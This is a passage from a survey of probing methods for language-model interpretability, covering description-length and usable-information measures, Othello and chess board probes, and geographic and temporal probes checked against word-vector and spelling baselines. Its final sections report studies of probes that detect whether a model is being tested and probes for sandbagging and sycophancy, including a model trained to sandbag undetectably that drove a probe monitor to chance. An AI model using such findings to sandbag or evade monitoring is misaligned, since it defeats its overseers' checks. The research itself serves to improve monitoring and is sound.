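*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) combines accuracy and effort in one number. Alice and Bob both have the activations, x, but only Alice has the labels, y, and she wants to send them in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. A probability of 0.9 takes 0.15 bits, and one of 0.01 takes 6.6. Since Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, the total must also include the bits needed to get one to him.

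In the online code, they build the probe as they go. Alice sends the first t₁ labels at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Both of them train an identical probe on these, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With S blocks, the description length is

L(online) = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i+1 | activations in block i+1)

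where the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1 and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. A probe that needs many examples pays for its bad early predictions.

In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights, θ, but only as precisely as necessary:

L(variational) = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

Here α is a distribution over weights that the sender and receiver agreed on beforehand, and β is the distribution after training. The first term is the number of extra bits needed to describe β starting from α. The second is the average number of bits needed to encode the labels when the weights are drawn from β. Weights that can vary without harming the predictions take few bits to send.

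Voita and Titov tried both codes on Hewitt and Liang's control task. On ELMo's initial word vectors, before any context enters, their probe got 93.7% of the real tags right and 96.3% of the random ones, so selectivity was negative. But the online description length was 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones, which means the random tags were much harder to learn. After the first contextual layer, the lengths were 96 and 515 kilobits. The variational code also removes units that the probe doesn't need. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. At the first contextual layer of ELMo, the code kept 55 and 35 of these units for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. Voita and Titov then repeated the test on the word vectors with ten probe settings. Description length ranked the two tasks correctly in all ten, and accuracy ranked them correctly in only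 two.

Description length can also show a larger difference between trained and untrained networks than accuracy does. With random weights above ELMo's word vectors, part-of-speech accuracy at the first layer fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code length rose from 192 to 294 kilobits. The one exception was the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. At the second layer, the variational code was shorter for the random network (54.3 kilobits against 56.8), while the online code was shorter for the trained one (55 against 65). The choice of code can evidently matter when differences are small. Researchers still use the method, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

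Usable information measures ease of extraction by specifying who is doing the extracting. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, begin with an encrypted message. In Shannon's theory it contains as much information as the plain text, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For everyone else it is useless. They therefore choose a family V of allowed predictors and define

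H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average loss, −log f[x](y), of any predictor f in V

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible function, I_V is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise, I_V equals R² multiplied by the variance of Y, so R², the usual score for a linear probe, already measures usable information.

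Suppose an activation encodes a disc's owner and whose turn it is along separate directions, and all four combinations are equally common. A linear probe then has zero bits of usable information about the disc's colour, while a probe with a small hidden layer has one bit. For ownership, even a linear probe has one bit.

Under this definition, computation can create usable information, as when someone decrypts a message or a network turns a list of moves into a board. To say that a network has learned a state is then to say that its activations contain more usable information about the state than the moves do, for the same V. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also describes a conditional version, which is the usable information that one variable adds to what another already provides. Garg's test of disc colour had this form, since it measured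 whether activations improved on a summary of the moves.

Usable information depends on the best probe in V, regardless of how many examples it takes to find it. Description length also takes into account how hard that probe is to find. Xu and colleagues prove that a limited sample gives a reliable estimate of usable information when V is simple, and warn that a complex V can lead to overfitting. Researchers still have to choose the probe, but both measures make that choice explicit.

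### Linear or nonlinear

The usual argument for linear probes is that they do little computation of their own. They also suit the transformer architecture. Each attention layer and each MLP begins by taking weighted sums of the residual stream, so the next layer can use a linearly decodable fact directly. A linear probe also gives a direction along which to edit the activation in an intervention.

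None of this shows that networks must represent facts linearly. Their MLPs contain nonlinear steps, so a later layer could extract a fact that no linear probe can read. Linear probes can also memorize, as the 71.2% on random tags shows. Pimentel and colleagues accept that simple probes can reveal how information is structured, but think they are unsuitable for measuring how much information there is. Much of the dispute goes away once researchers state which of the two they are measuring.

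Another difficulty is that some features are not single directions. Lee and colleagues list several found by other researchers, including days of the week arranged in a circle, numbers along a helix, and dates and years along curved surfaces. A linear probe can succeed on such features and still miss their shape. If the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle in two dimensions, a linear classifier can identify all of them, because each day lies furthest out in its own direction. The classifier would find seven directions and reach 100% accuracy without showing that Sunday is next to Monday. A linear probe that predicts the day as a number from 1 to 7 would reach an R² of only about 0.66, since no straight line through a circle puts the days in order. A probe with two outputs, the sine and cosine of the day's angle, would reach an R² of 1.

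### A probe with shared parts

The standard linear probe for Othello has 192 separate directions, one for each of 3 labels on each of 64 squares. Nothing in it connects "mine on D4" with "mine on D5". Lee and colleagues built a probe that connects them by using tensor product representations, a scheme from the 1990s for encoding which item fills which role. Here the roles are the squares, and the items are "mine", "yours" and "empty", which Lee and colleagues call colours.

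The probe learns a vector r for each square, a vector f for each colour, and a linear map M. It first turns the activation h into a table of numbers, the binding matrix

B = M(h)

and then scores colour c on square s as

score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c

With 52 entries in each square vector and two in each colour vector, the probe reached 99% accuracy, the same as separate linear probes. It has 64 × 52 + 3 × 2 + 52 × 2 × 512 = 56,582 parameters, about 57.5% of the linear probes' 98,304.

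Part of the reduction in parameters is unrelated to the board, because a softmax over three labels depends only on the differences between their scores and so needs only two directions per square. A linear probe with two directions per square would have 65,536 parameters, and the new probe has only 14% fewer.

Once the vectors are fixed, each score is again a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so the structured probe is a linear probe with constraints. Multiplying out its weights gives 192 directions, which Lee and colleagues compared with those of independently trained linear probes. With 64 entries per square vector, the two sets matched almost perfectly, but at that size each square can have its own entry, so the structured probe merely rewrites the linear probe. The result at 56 entries is more informative, because the directions were still very similar even though the squares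 had to share entries.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether any compression would have worked as well. They compressed the linear probe's weights with truncated singular value decomposition, a standard method that keeps only the most important patterns. With as many parameters as the structured probe, the compressed probe reached 85%, and it needed about 1.5 times as many to reach 99%. The comparison somewhat favours the structured probe, because they trained it under its constraint but compressed the linear probe only after training.

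The strongest evidence of shared structure comes from the square vectors. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were also its neighbours on the board. The row and column distances between squares explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. Lee and colleagues then replaced Othello-GPT's activations with sums of random vectors, one for each combination of square and colour. A structured probe on these also reached 99% accuracy, but the distances explained only 24% of the variation. When they instead gave the squares random colours, the distances explained 3%. The difference in geometry therefore suggests that the network relates squares to one another, which high accuracy alone doesn't show. A set of 192 separate directions could contain the same geometry, but the researcher would have to look for it afterwards.

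Lee and colleagues then edited the board through the probe. To change a square, they swapped its old colour vector for a new one in B, translated the change back into an edit of the activation, and applied it at every layer for the latest move. On 1,000 held-out positions, the legal moves Othello-GPT predicted after the edit matched the edited board with almost no errors, even when several squares were changed. However, they tried ten strengths for each edit in each position, which makes a low error rate easier to reach. Edits along ordinary linear directions worked equally well. The interventions therefore support the view that Othello-GPT uses the board, but they aren't evidence that it computes with separate squares and colours, and Lee and colleagues say they don't claim that it does.

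### Choosing a size and reporting the curve

Rather than defend one probe size, a study can report how the score changes with size. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Compare the number of independent training examples with the number of dimensions. If there are fewer than about ten examples per dimension, collect more, penalize large weights, or reduce the dimensions before probing.
2. Start with a linear probe squeezed through a few weighted sums, then remove the limit, then add hidden layers of perhaps 10, 100 and 1,000 units. If the state has known parts, include a structured probe.
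3. Tune each probe's weight penalty on validation data, and repeat the training with several random seeds.
4. Train every size on an untrained network and on the input itself as well. Where something recurs between training and test data, add a control task.
5. Plot all the held-out scores against capacity. The number of weights will do as a measure within one kind of probe, and control accuracy on the same activations allows a rough comparison between kinds.
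6. Repeat the main comparison with 1%, 10% and 100% of the training data, or report the online description length.
7. Name the smallest probe that comes close to the best score, and report the margin over the baselines at that size.

For disc colour in Othello, the probe's score on the trained network rises sharply only when the probe gains a hidden layer, while its score on the untrained network barely changes. This pattern is a reason to try other labels. If the baseline scores rise along with the trained network's, the probe is probably computing the state itself, and a high score from the largest probes is no evidence that the network learned the state.

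## Comparing with simpler sources of the same information: places and dates

Unlike a list of Othello moves, which determines the board, the name "Timbuktu" doesn't determine a latitude. A network can connect the two only by learning something from its training text, so a good probe score for places suggests that it did. It is harder to tell what the network learned, because ordinary word statistics also contain a good deal of geography and history.

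### A map from the names of places

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They compiled three datasets of places and three of dated items. They ran each name through the model, saved the residual stream at the name's last token, and fitted a linear probe by ridge regression, which chooses the weights W that minimize

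‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Each row of A is one activation, Y contains the coordinates or dates, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. The table gives R² on held-out names for probes of activations 60% of the way through the 70-billion-parameter model. The nonlinear probe had 256 hidden units.

| Dataset | Names | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
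| US places | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe raised the score by at most 0.015 and lowered it on three of the six datasets, so a weighted sum of the activations captures nearly everything these probes could find. Scores rose through the first half of the model's layers and then levelled off. Prompting the model for the coordinates made little difference. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models have the "basic ingredients of a world model".

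### How a probe could supply the geography

Gurnee and Tegmark also described how their probe could succeed on a network that has no map. The network might have a separate feature for each country, which is on only for places in that country. The probe could then give each feature a weight equal to the country's latitude.

Take three invented countries with three cities each. Arland's cities are at latitudes 7, 10 and 13, Bresia's at 27, 30 and 33, and Corvia's at 47, 50 and 53. The network's only relevant features are a, b and c, which equal 1 for cities in Arland, Bresia and Corvia respectively and 0 for all others. A linear probe can compute

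latitude = 10a + 30b + 50c

The probe is off by 3 degrees for six cities and exactly right for the other three, so its squared errors add up to 54. Guessing the average latitude of 30 every time gives a total of 2,454, so R² is 1 − 54/2,454, or about 0.98. But the order of the countries comes from the researcher's labels, since nothing in the network puts Bresia between the other two. If Bresia and Corvia changed places on the map and the network stayed the same, a new probe would learn 10a + 50b + 30c and score 0.98 again.

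Countries are small enough relative to the world that a place's country predicts its coordinates well. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) assigned every place in the world dataset the average position of its country and obtained an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. These scores are higher than those of any Llama-2 probe.

### Leaving out whole countries

We can tell the two kinds of network apart by training the probe on Arland and Bresia alone. If one feature of the network varies with latitude, the probe can learn to use it from those two countries and should place Corvia near 50. If the network has only a, b and c, then c is zero in every training example, so the probe gives it no weight. A probe with a constant term would then place every city in Corvia at 20, the average latitude of the training cities.

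Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data and measured the proximity error. For each place, this is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to that place's true position than its own prediction is. Chance is 0.5. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the average error rose from 0.071 when the country was in the training data to 0.164 when it was left out. The error rose from 0.121 to 0.188 for left-out US states, and from 0.262 to 0.433, not far from chance, for left-out New York boroughs. It hardly changed for left-out centuries (0.115 to 0.119), but most centuries have neighbours on both sides in the training data.

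The probes tended to place a left-out country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the network has learned the geography and that the probe memorizes how to convert it into degrees, but acknowledged that features for larger regions could also produce this result. Suppose the invented network also has a feature s for cold winters, which is on for Bresia and Corvia. A probe trained on Arland and Bresia with a light penalty divides the 20 degrees between them equally among a, b and s. Corvia differs from Bresia in lacking b, so its predicted latitude is 30 − 6.7 = 23.3. This is on the correct side of the average but far short of 50, much like the predictions for real countries.

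Leaving a whole continent out of the probe's training data removes most of these regional clues. When Barenholtz did this for each of five continents, R² for Llama-2's 7-billion-parameter version fell from 0.89 for both coordinates to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. A linear probe for longitude would also fail on a network that represented places as points on a globe, because longitude is not a weighted sum of a point's positions along three axes. Latitude is much closer to one, so the latitude result is stronger evidence against a single map that a linear probe can read everywhere.

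Gurnee and Tegmark also trained probes on only the activations' main principal components, the directions along which they vary most, which reduced the number of probe weights by a factor of 100 to 1,000. With more components, the probes put places and dates in roughly the right order well before they predicted coordinates and dates accurately. Such small probes have little room to memorize a position for every country, so this is better evidence that the network itself has some geographical order, though it doesn't show where that order came from.

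### Word vectors and spelling

Barenholtz repeated the analysis with static word vectors, which are the same in every context and pass through no layers, in place of the model's activations. He used fastText, GloVe and Word2Vec, which compute a word's 300 numbers from the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. To represent "Columbia University", he averaged the vectors for "Columbia" and "University". He kept the original training and test split and used the same kind of ridge probe. An early version of his paper also analysed 272 cities, but the latest version drops them, and all the figures here come from the full datasets.

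Word vectors from GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText reached an R² of 0.50, 0.56 and 0.59 for world places, and 0.50, 0.42 and 0.57 for year of death. The published scores for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 are 0.88 and 0.79, so more than half of each score is available without a transformer. Llama-2's layers contribute the rest. The larger size of its activations doesn't explain the difference, because cutting them to 300 principal components lowered R² by only 0.01 to 0.02. Its input vectors don't explain it either. When Barenholtz averaged them over all the tokens in a name, he got an R² of 0.53 for latitude, 0.60 for longitude and 0.52 for year of death.

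The first half may not even require the meanings of words. Garg trained predictors on counts of the two- to four-letter sequences in each name. Spelling leaves some of the variance unexplained, and the last column below gives the share of that remainder that the 70-billion-parameter model's probe explains, calculated as (probe − spelling) / (1 − spelling).

| Dataset | Spelling | Llama-2 7B probe | Llama-2 70B probe | Share of the remainder (70B) |
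|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 58% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 86% |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 54% |

Spelling does slightly better than the word vectors on world places and historical figures, although Garg also allowed nonlinear predictors. Some names contain strong clues to the location. About a quarter of the entries in the world dataset originally ended with a state or province, which Gurnee and Tegmark moved to the front, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". New York names often include a borough or a number. In New York, the largest model's score is within the margin of error of the spelling baseline, although Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that its lead there might be an early sign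 of a map of the city. For the world and the United States, the probes score well above that baseline.

### Why word statistics contain a map

To find out what a probe on word vectors might be using, Barenholtz looked for words whose similarity to place names changes with latitude or longitude. Names of places further east are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names further west are closer to "ucla", "purdue" and "anaheim". Southern places are closer to "mozambican", "australians" and "dengue", while northern places are closer to words with no obvious connection, such as "theorem" and "xerox". Some words' similarity to place names correlates with a coordinate at up to 0.45, though none of the words refers to a coordinate. Deleting the directions associated with country names lowered GloVe's R² for latitude from 0.47 to about 0.38, while deleting those for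 comparable random words lowered it by about 0.03. Country names evidently matter, but most of the signal remains without them.

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically why such a map should be linear. They assume that how often two years appear near each other, relative to how common each is, depends only on the gap between them. They prove that, under this assumption, the principal components of word vectors learned from the text are waves along the timeline. A linear probe can use the slowest waves to separate distant years, and each faster wave it can use makes its estimate more precise. The same reasoning applies to places in two dimensions. They found these shapes in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of a large language model.

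The shapes are also robust. The months of the year form a circle, and most of the circle remains when every sentence that mentions two months is removed from the statistics. The use of many other words varies with the season, and "July" and "August" stay close because both appear near the same summer words.

This result weakens the argument from principal components, since the leading directions of word vectors have the same kind of order. But it also gives less reason to dismiss word statistics. If text about neighbouring places is similar because the places are close together, a vector that summarizes the text recovers information about their positions, and the word vectors could reasonably be called a crude map. They are still a simpler source of the same information, so a claim that a transformer learned more has to rest on the difference between its activations and the word vectors.

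### What the transformer adds

An average of word vectors can't distinguish two places with the same name. Barenholtz therefore tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a fixed vector for each Wikipedia article as well as for each word. The article vectors cover 89% of the places and 63% of the historical figures. The table compares probes on those places and figures.

| Source | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, years |
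|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 |
| fastText, averaged over the name | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.62 | 160 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, words in the name | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 |

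Barenholtz concludes that the entity vectors match Pythia on coordinates and Llama-2 on year of death. On coordinates, this is true of R², but Pythia's typical error is half that of the entity vectors. R² squares the errors, so predicting the wrong continent for a few places can cancel out many accurate predictions. The comparison also favours the entity vectors in two ways. They are already matched to the right place or person, whereas a transformer has to identify the place or person from the name. They were also trained on Wikipedia, the source of most of the place data. Barenholtz therefore treats them as proof that fixed associations can support this much decoding, not as a fair competitor.

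His main argument is that most of the transformers' advantage lies in assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. To measure order within countries, he subtracted each country's average from both the predictions and the true values and correlated what was left. Llama-2 scored 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. When he replaced each Llama-2 prediction with the average prediction for the place's true country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, so the gain from knowing the country for certain outweighed the loss of all detail within countries.

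Another of his tests gave a result more favorable to the transformer. He removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear function of the country could predict, then trained a new probe on the remainder. The new probe's correlations within countries were 0.55 and 0.53, well above those of the original probe, whose weights probably served mostly to separate countries. The correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39 after he also removed what word vectors could predict. So the activations contain some finer geographic information that neither the country nor the word vectors explain. Features for provinces and states could account for it, just as features for countries could account for the world map.

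Barenholtz argues that accurate decoding, even on new names, cannot distinguish a model of the world from richer word associations. He doesn't claim that language models lack a world model. The evidence supports his argument for these probes, and it also supports the more modest claim that the transformers learned something about places that averaged word vectors don't contain. The largest model he tested had 7 billion parameters, so his results don't show whether larger ones do better within countries or on new continents.

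### Moving a city

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model uses its internal map of places. They studied two models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They trained probes for the coordinates of cities, then used the probes' gradients to edit the activations so that the decoded position moved towards the city's true location or away from it.

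In the first experiment, a classifier read the city's country from the model's last layer. Edits towards the city's true location made the classifier more accurate, edits away from it made the classifier less accurate, and random noise had no effect. Editing Tokyo's location to Buenos Aires raised the scores for South American countries and lowered those for Asian countries, but not by enough to change the classifier's answer. The classifier is itself a probe, so this experiment shows that the edit reaches later layers, but not that the model's own output depends on it.

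The second experiment tested whether GPT-Neo's next word was the right country after a prompt stating that a city "is located in the country of". Moving the activations eighty steps towards the true location raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while moving them eighty steps away lowered it by 49.6 points, to almost zero. GPT-Neo had therefore been right only about half the time, which is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' suggestion that it was already near its limit and better coordinates could not help. If it worked out countries from coordinates, correcting the coordinates should have fixed some of its errors. The large fall is easier to produce, because steps that keep increasing a probe's error can push an activation far outside its normal range and damage other information in it.

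*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) objects to scoring these edits against the true answers, because a model could rely on an incorrect map. In that case, the test is whether the model's answers follow the map.

Even if the Tokyo edit worked cleanly, the model might still be using country features. In the invented network, the latitude probe has weights of 10, 30 and 50, so an edit toward the north raises Corvia's feature five times as much as Arland's. The model would then favour Corvia whether or not it represented latitude. An edit that moved a city within one country would be much better evidence of a map if it changed the model's answer about which of two neighbouring towns was closer.

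Gurnee and Tegmark's own interventions have a similar limitation. Fixing the value of one neuron in the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 changed the decade the model gave for a song, a film and a book. When they switched off one "space neuron", the model lost the most accuracy on words such as "Europe" at the end of a sentence about a volcano or an old city. These neurons affect the output, but information about broad regions and periods would be enough to explain the examples.

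### Newer models

*GPSBench* (2026) asked 14 language models to match coordinates to places and also found that they identified countries much more accurately than cities. GPT-5.1 chose the right country 81.1% of the time and the right city 12.9% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.5% and 23.0%. A model might contain finer information that it fails to use in its answers, but these scores give little reason to expect that the high R² for the world reflects a detailed map.

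Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, asked three newer open models to describe locations in Los Angeles and London from their coordinates. Before further training, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3.5-9B did worse than descriptions drawn at random from the training data, and Gemma-4-12B did only slightly better. Chu and colleagues then trained the models on descriptions from Airbnb listings. Models given coordinates as text were best at recalling descriptions of locations in the training data, but models given a continuous encoding of the location did better in parts of the city that the training data left out. Recall of known places is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can describe places outside its training data, so probing studies also need to leave out whole regions.

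*Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (Radouane, Moreno and Tamine, 2026) also lacks a simpler baseline. It trained linear probes to classify questions about British districts by whether they concern direction, distance, topology (such as shared borders) or some combination. On Llama-3.1-8B and four Qwen3 models, the probes were over 99.9% accurate on random test questions and about 76% accurate on a region left out of training. But the questions contain phrases such as "far from" and "west of", so a count of the words should identify the type almost perfectly, and the probes' accuracy is little evidence of geographic knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B answered the yes-or-no versions of the questions correctly only 55% of the time.

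In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) order texts by date without training a probe. They subtract the average vector of a few late texts from that of a few early ones and rank all the other texts along the resulting direction. This recovered much of the chronological order of presidential speeches and news articles from commercial models that reveal only their output vectors. As a control, they repeat the procedure with example texts chosen at random, regardless of date. The method leaves less room for memorization than a probe does, but speeches from 1990 and 2015 also differ in topics and vocabulary, so word vectors remain the right comparison.

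*What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in languages with plenty of training text, models tend to be better at date arithmetic and similar tasks when a linear probe can read written dates more accurately from their activations. More capable models may simply do better on both measures, so the correlation doesn't show that models calculate with the dates the probe decodes.

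### Baselines in order

Researchers should give every baseline the same names, data split and tuning as the main probe, and report scores within countries or centuries as well as overall. The usual baselines, from the easiest to beat to the most demanding, are:

1. **The majority class, or the average for a quantity.** R² already includes this comparison. A probe that beats it has found some information about the fact, but the spelling of a name may be enough.
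2. **An untrained network.** Beating it shows that training made the fact easier to read. In Othello, such a network already revealed which squares were occupied. With place names, a probe could learn from recurring tokens such as "Iowa" even if their vectors were random. Garg's spelling counts test for much the same clue without running a network.
3. **The trained network's input embeddings, averaged over the name.** Beating them shows that the layers add something to the separate tokens. For Llama-2, they raised R² for latitude from 0.53 to 0.88.
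4. **Static word vectors, and entity vectors where they exist.** Beating word vectors shows that the network has more than the averaged associations of the words in a name. Beating entity vectors as well makes it unlikely that the whole advantage comes from identifying the right place or person. Richer associations could still explain either result.
5. **Smaller models trained on the same text.** Beating them shows that size makes the fact easier to decode, as when R² for world places rose from 0.881 to 0.911 between the smallest and largest Llama-2 models. It doesn't show that the larger model represents the fact in a different way, since it may only be better at using the same clues. Comparing Pythia with Llama-2 is less informative, because Llama-2 was trained on nearly seven times as much text.

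## Removing shortcuts from the labels and the data split

Baselines using word vectors and spelling counts test whether a probe could have gotten its answer from the input alone. A dataset can also contain shortcuts that the researcher introduced while collecting it. If every sentence about a full box is longer than every sentence about an empty one, a probe for "full" can succeed by detecting sentence length. This is spurious decodability, in which the probe predicts the label from something that merely correlates with it in the data. Ordinary held-out accuracy won't reveal the problem because the test sentences contain the same shortcut.

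*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) demonstrates the effect with synthetic text and a representation that lacks the probed concept but contains another feature. When the feature and the concept were uncorrelated, the probe's accuracy was about 50%, which is chance level. Accuracy rose with the correlation, although the concept was still absent. If the feature agrees with the label in 90% of examples, a probe that reads only the feature will be right 90% of the time.

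### Format

Researchers who need examples of several kinds of reasoning often take each kind from a different benchmark. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects probes. They gave the open language model Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks: LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, ARC-Challenge for induction, and αNLI, which asks for the best explanation of two observations, for abduction. A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

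A probe for the name of the benchmark also scored 100%, as it had to, since the two sets of labels were identical. The benchmarks differ in format as well. αNLI offers two possible answers and the others offer four, so a classifier that knew only the number of options could get all of αNLI and half of the rest right, or 67%. (Sahoo and colleagues report only 33.3% for their classifier of this kind.)

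They then predicted each activation from the source benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response, subtracted the prediction, and trained a new probe on the remainder. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, when chance was 33.3%. This test can't establish Sahoo and colleagues' conclusion that format explains the entire separation. Each class comes from a different benchmark, so subtracting what the source predicts makes the average activations of the three classes nearly equal, leaving a linear probe almost nothing to use. This would happen even if the network represented the three kinds of reasoning perfectly. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may remove genuine signal. When they kept only the two benchmarks with four options, the probe was still nearly perfect, so the number of options can't explain the entire separation. Vocabulary, subject matter or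 the reasoning itself could be responsible, and this dataset can't be used to distinguish between them.

The remedy is to collect the missing combinations. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this for probes meant to detect whether a language model is being tested. Such probes are usually trained to separate benchmark questions from ordinary user requests. Devbunova had another model rewrite user requests as benchmark questions, and used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as casually worded tests. The table gives the percentage of prompts that linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as tests.

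| Prompts | Correct answer | Usual training | Training on all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | test | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Casual lines from a dialogue benchmark | test | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| User requests | not a test | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | not a test | 94.5 | 7.2 |

With the usual training, the probe had evidently learned to recognize the format of a benchmark. Devbunova had sampled user requests that matched the benchmark questions in length, so length was not the reason. The rewriting added another clue, because some rewritten questions included an answer. Until Devbunova removed these answers, the probe classified only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as tests.

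The probe trained on all four groups no longer depends on format, but it may still not have learned to recognize tests. Both groups of non-test prompts came from the same collection of user requests, so the probe could instead have learned the topics common in that collection. Running it on requests from a different collection would show whether it had.

### Position in the sequence

Every chess game starts from the same position, and many pieces stay where they are for a long time. A probe that could tell only how far a game had run would therefore place many pieces correctly. To address this problem, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, excluded pieces on their starting squares when scoring board reconstructions from a network trained on the text of chess games. After the network's first layer, where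 linear probes find very little information about the board, a reconstruction from the features of a sparse autoencoder reached an F1 score of 0.52. Without the pieces on their starting squares, the score fell to 0.01. For a linear probe on a later layer, leaving out these pieces and the empty squares lowered the score only from 0.99 to 0.98, so its success didn't depend on the shortcut.

Probes can also score well on an untrained network by using how far the game has progressed. On a copy of the chess network with random weights, linear probes reached an F1 of 0.89 for whether the player to move could still castle and 0.85 for whether that player still had a queen. Both become less likely as a game goes on. The scores for check and for pins, which depend on the exact arrangement of the pieces, were zero. Some of the high scores may also be due to how often the facts are true. If a fact is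 true in a share p of positions, always answering "yes" gives an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.85 when p is 0.74.

If position affects every label, there may be no obvious set of cases to leave out. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, instead used control labels to measure the influence of position. They had two language models reason step by step, copied single activations from this reasoning into a run in which the same model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They then used a linear probe to predict this outcome from the copied activation. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well using only information about an activation's position.

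Two controls adapt Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to position. The origin control gives all activations at a position the same random label, so a probe can predict the labels only by identifying the position. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. This preserves each position's success rate but breaks the link between an activation and its own outcome.

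Mehrafarin and Konstas scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. A probe that guesses at random scores 0.5. The table gives averages over 25 tasks.

| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

Position alone therefore explains only a small part of the probes' success. But neither control accounts for differences between questions. If nearly every activation succeeds on an easy question, a probe that detects easy questions will outperform both controls. To rule this out, we would have to compare activations from the same question.

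### Text that gives the answer away

If a story has just stated that the key is in the drawer, a probe for the key's location may succeed by detecting only the word "drawer". Safety researchers face a similar problem when they use probes to detect sandbagging (deliberately performing badly) or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), because the model's instructions or written reasoning may mention the behaviour. According to *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026), removing such text lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

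The same study trained models to show a behaviour without putting it into words. Probes scored 0.51 on the model trained to sandbag, compared with 0.89 in the unfiltered evaluation. A score of 0.51 is practically chance, so a monitor that performed this way would be useless. For biased behaviour, probes scored 0.58, compared with 0.74. The models differ as well as the text, so we can't attribute the whole difference in scores to the missing text.

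Garg found that the text of the conversations could also explain the success of published probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate on Llama-2-Chat's activations, while a classifier that used only short sequences of words and letters from the conversations was 92% to 98% accurate. The conversations were role-plays designed to reveal these attributes. Because the text alone is enough to predict the attributes, the probes' accuracy on these conversations can't show whether the model represents its users.

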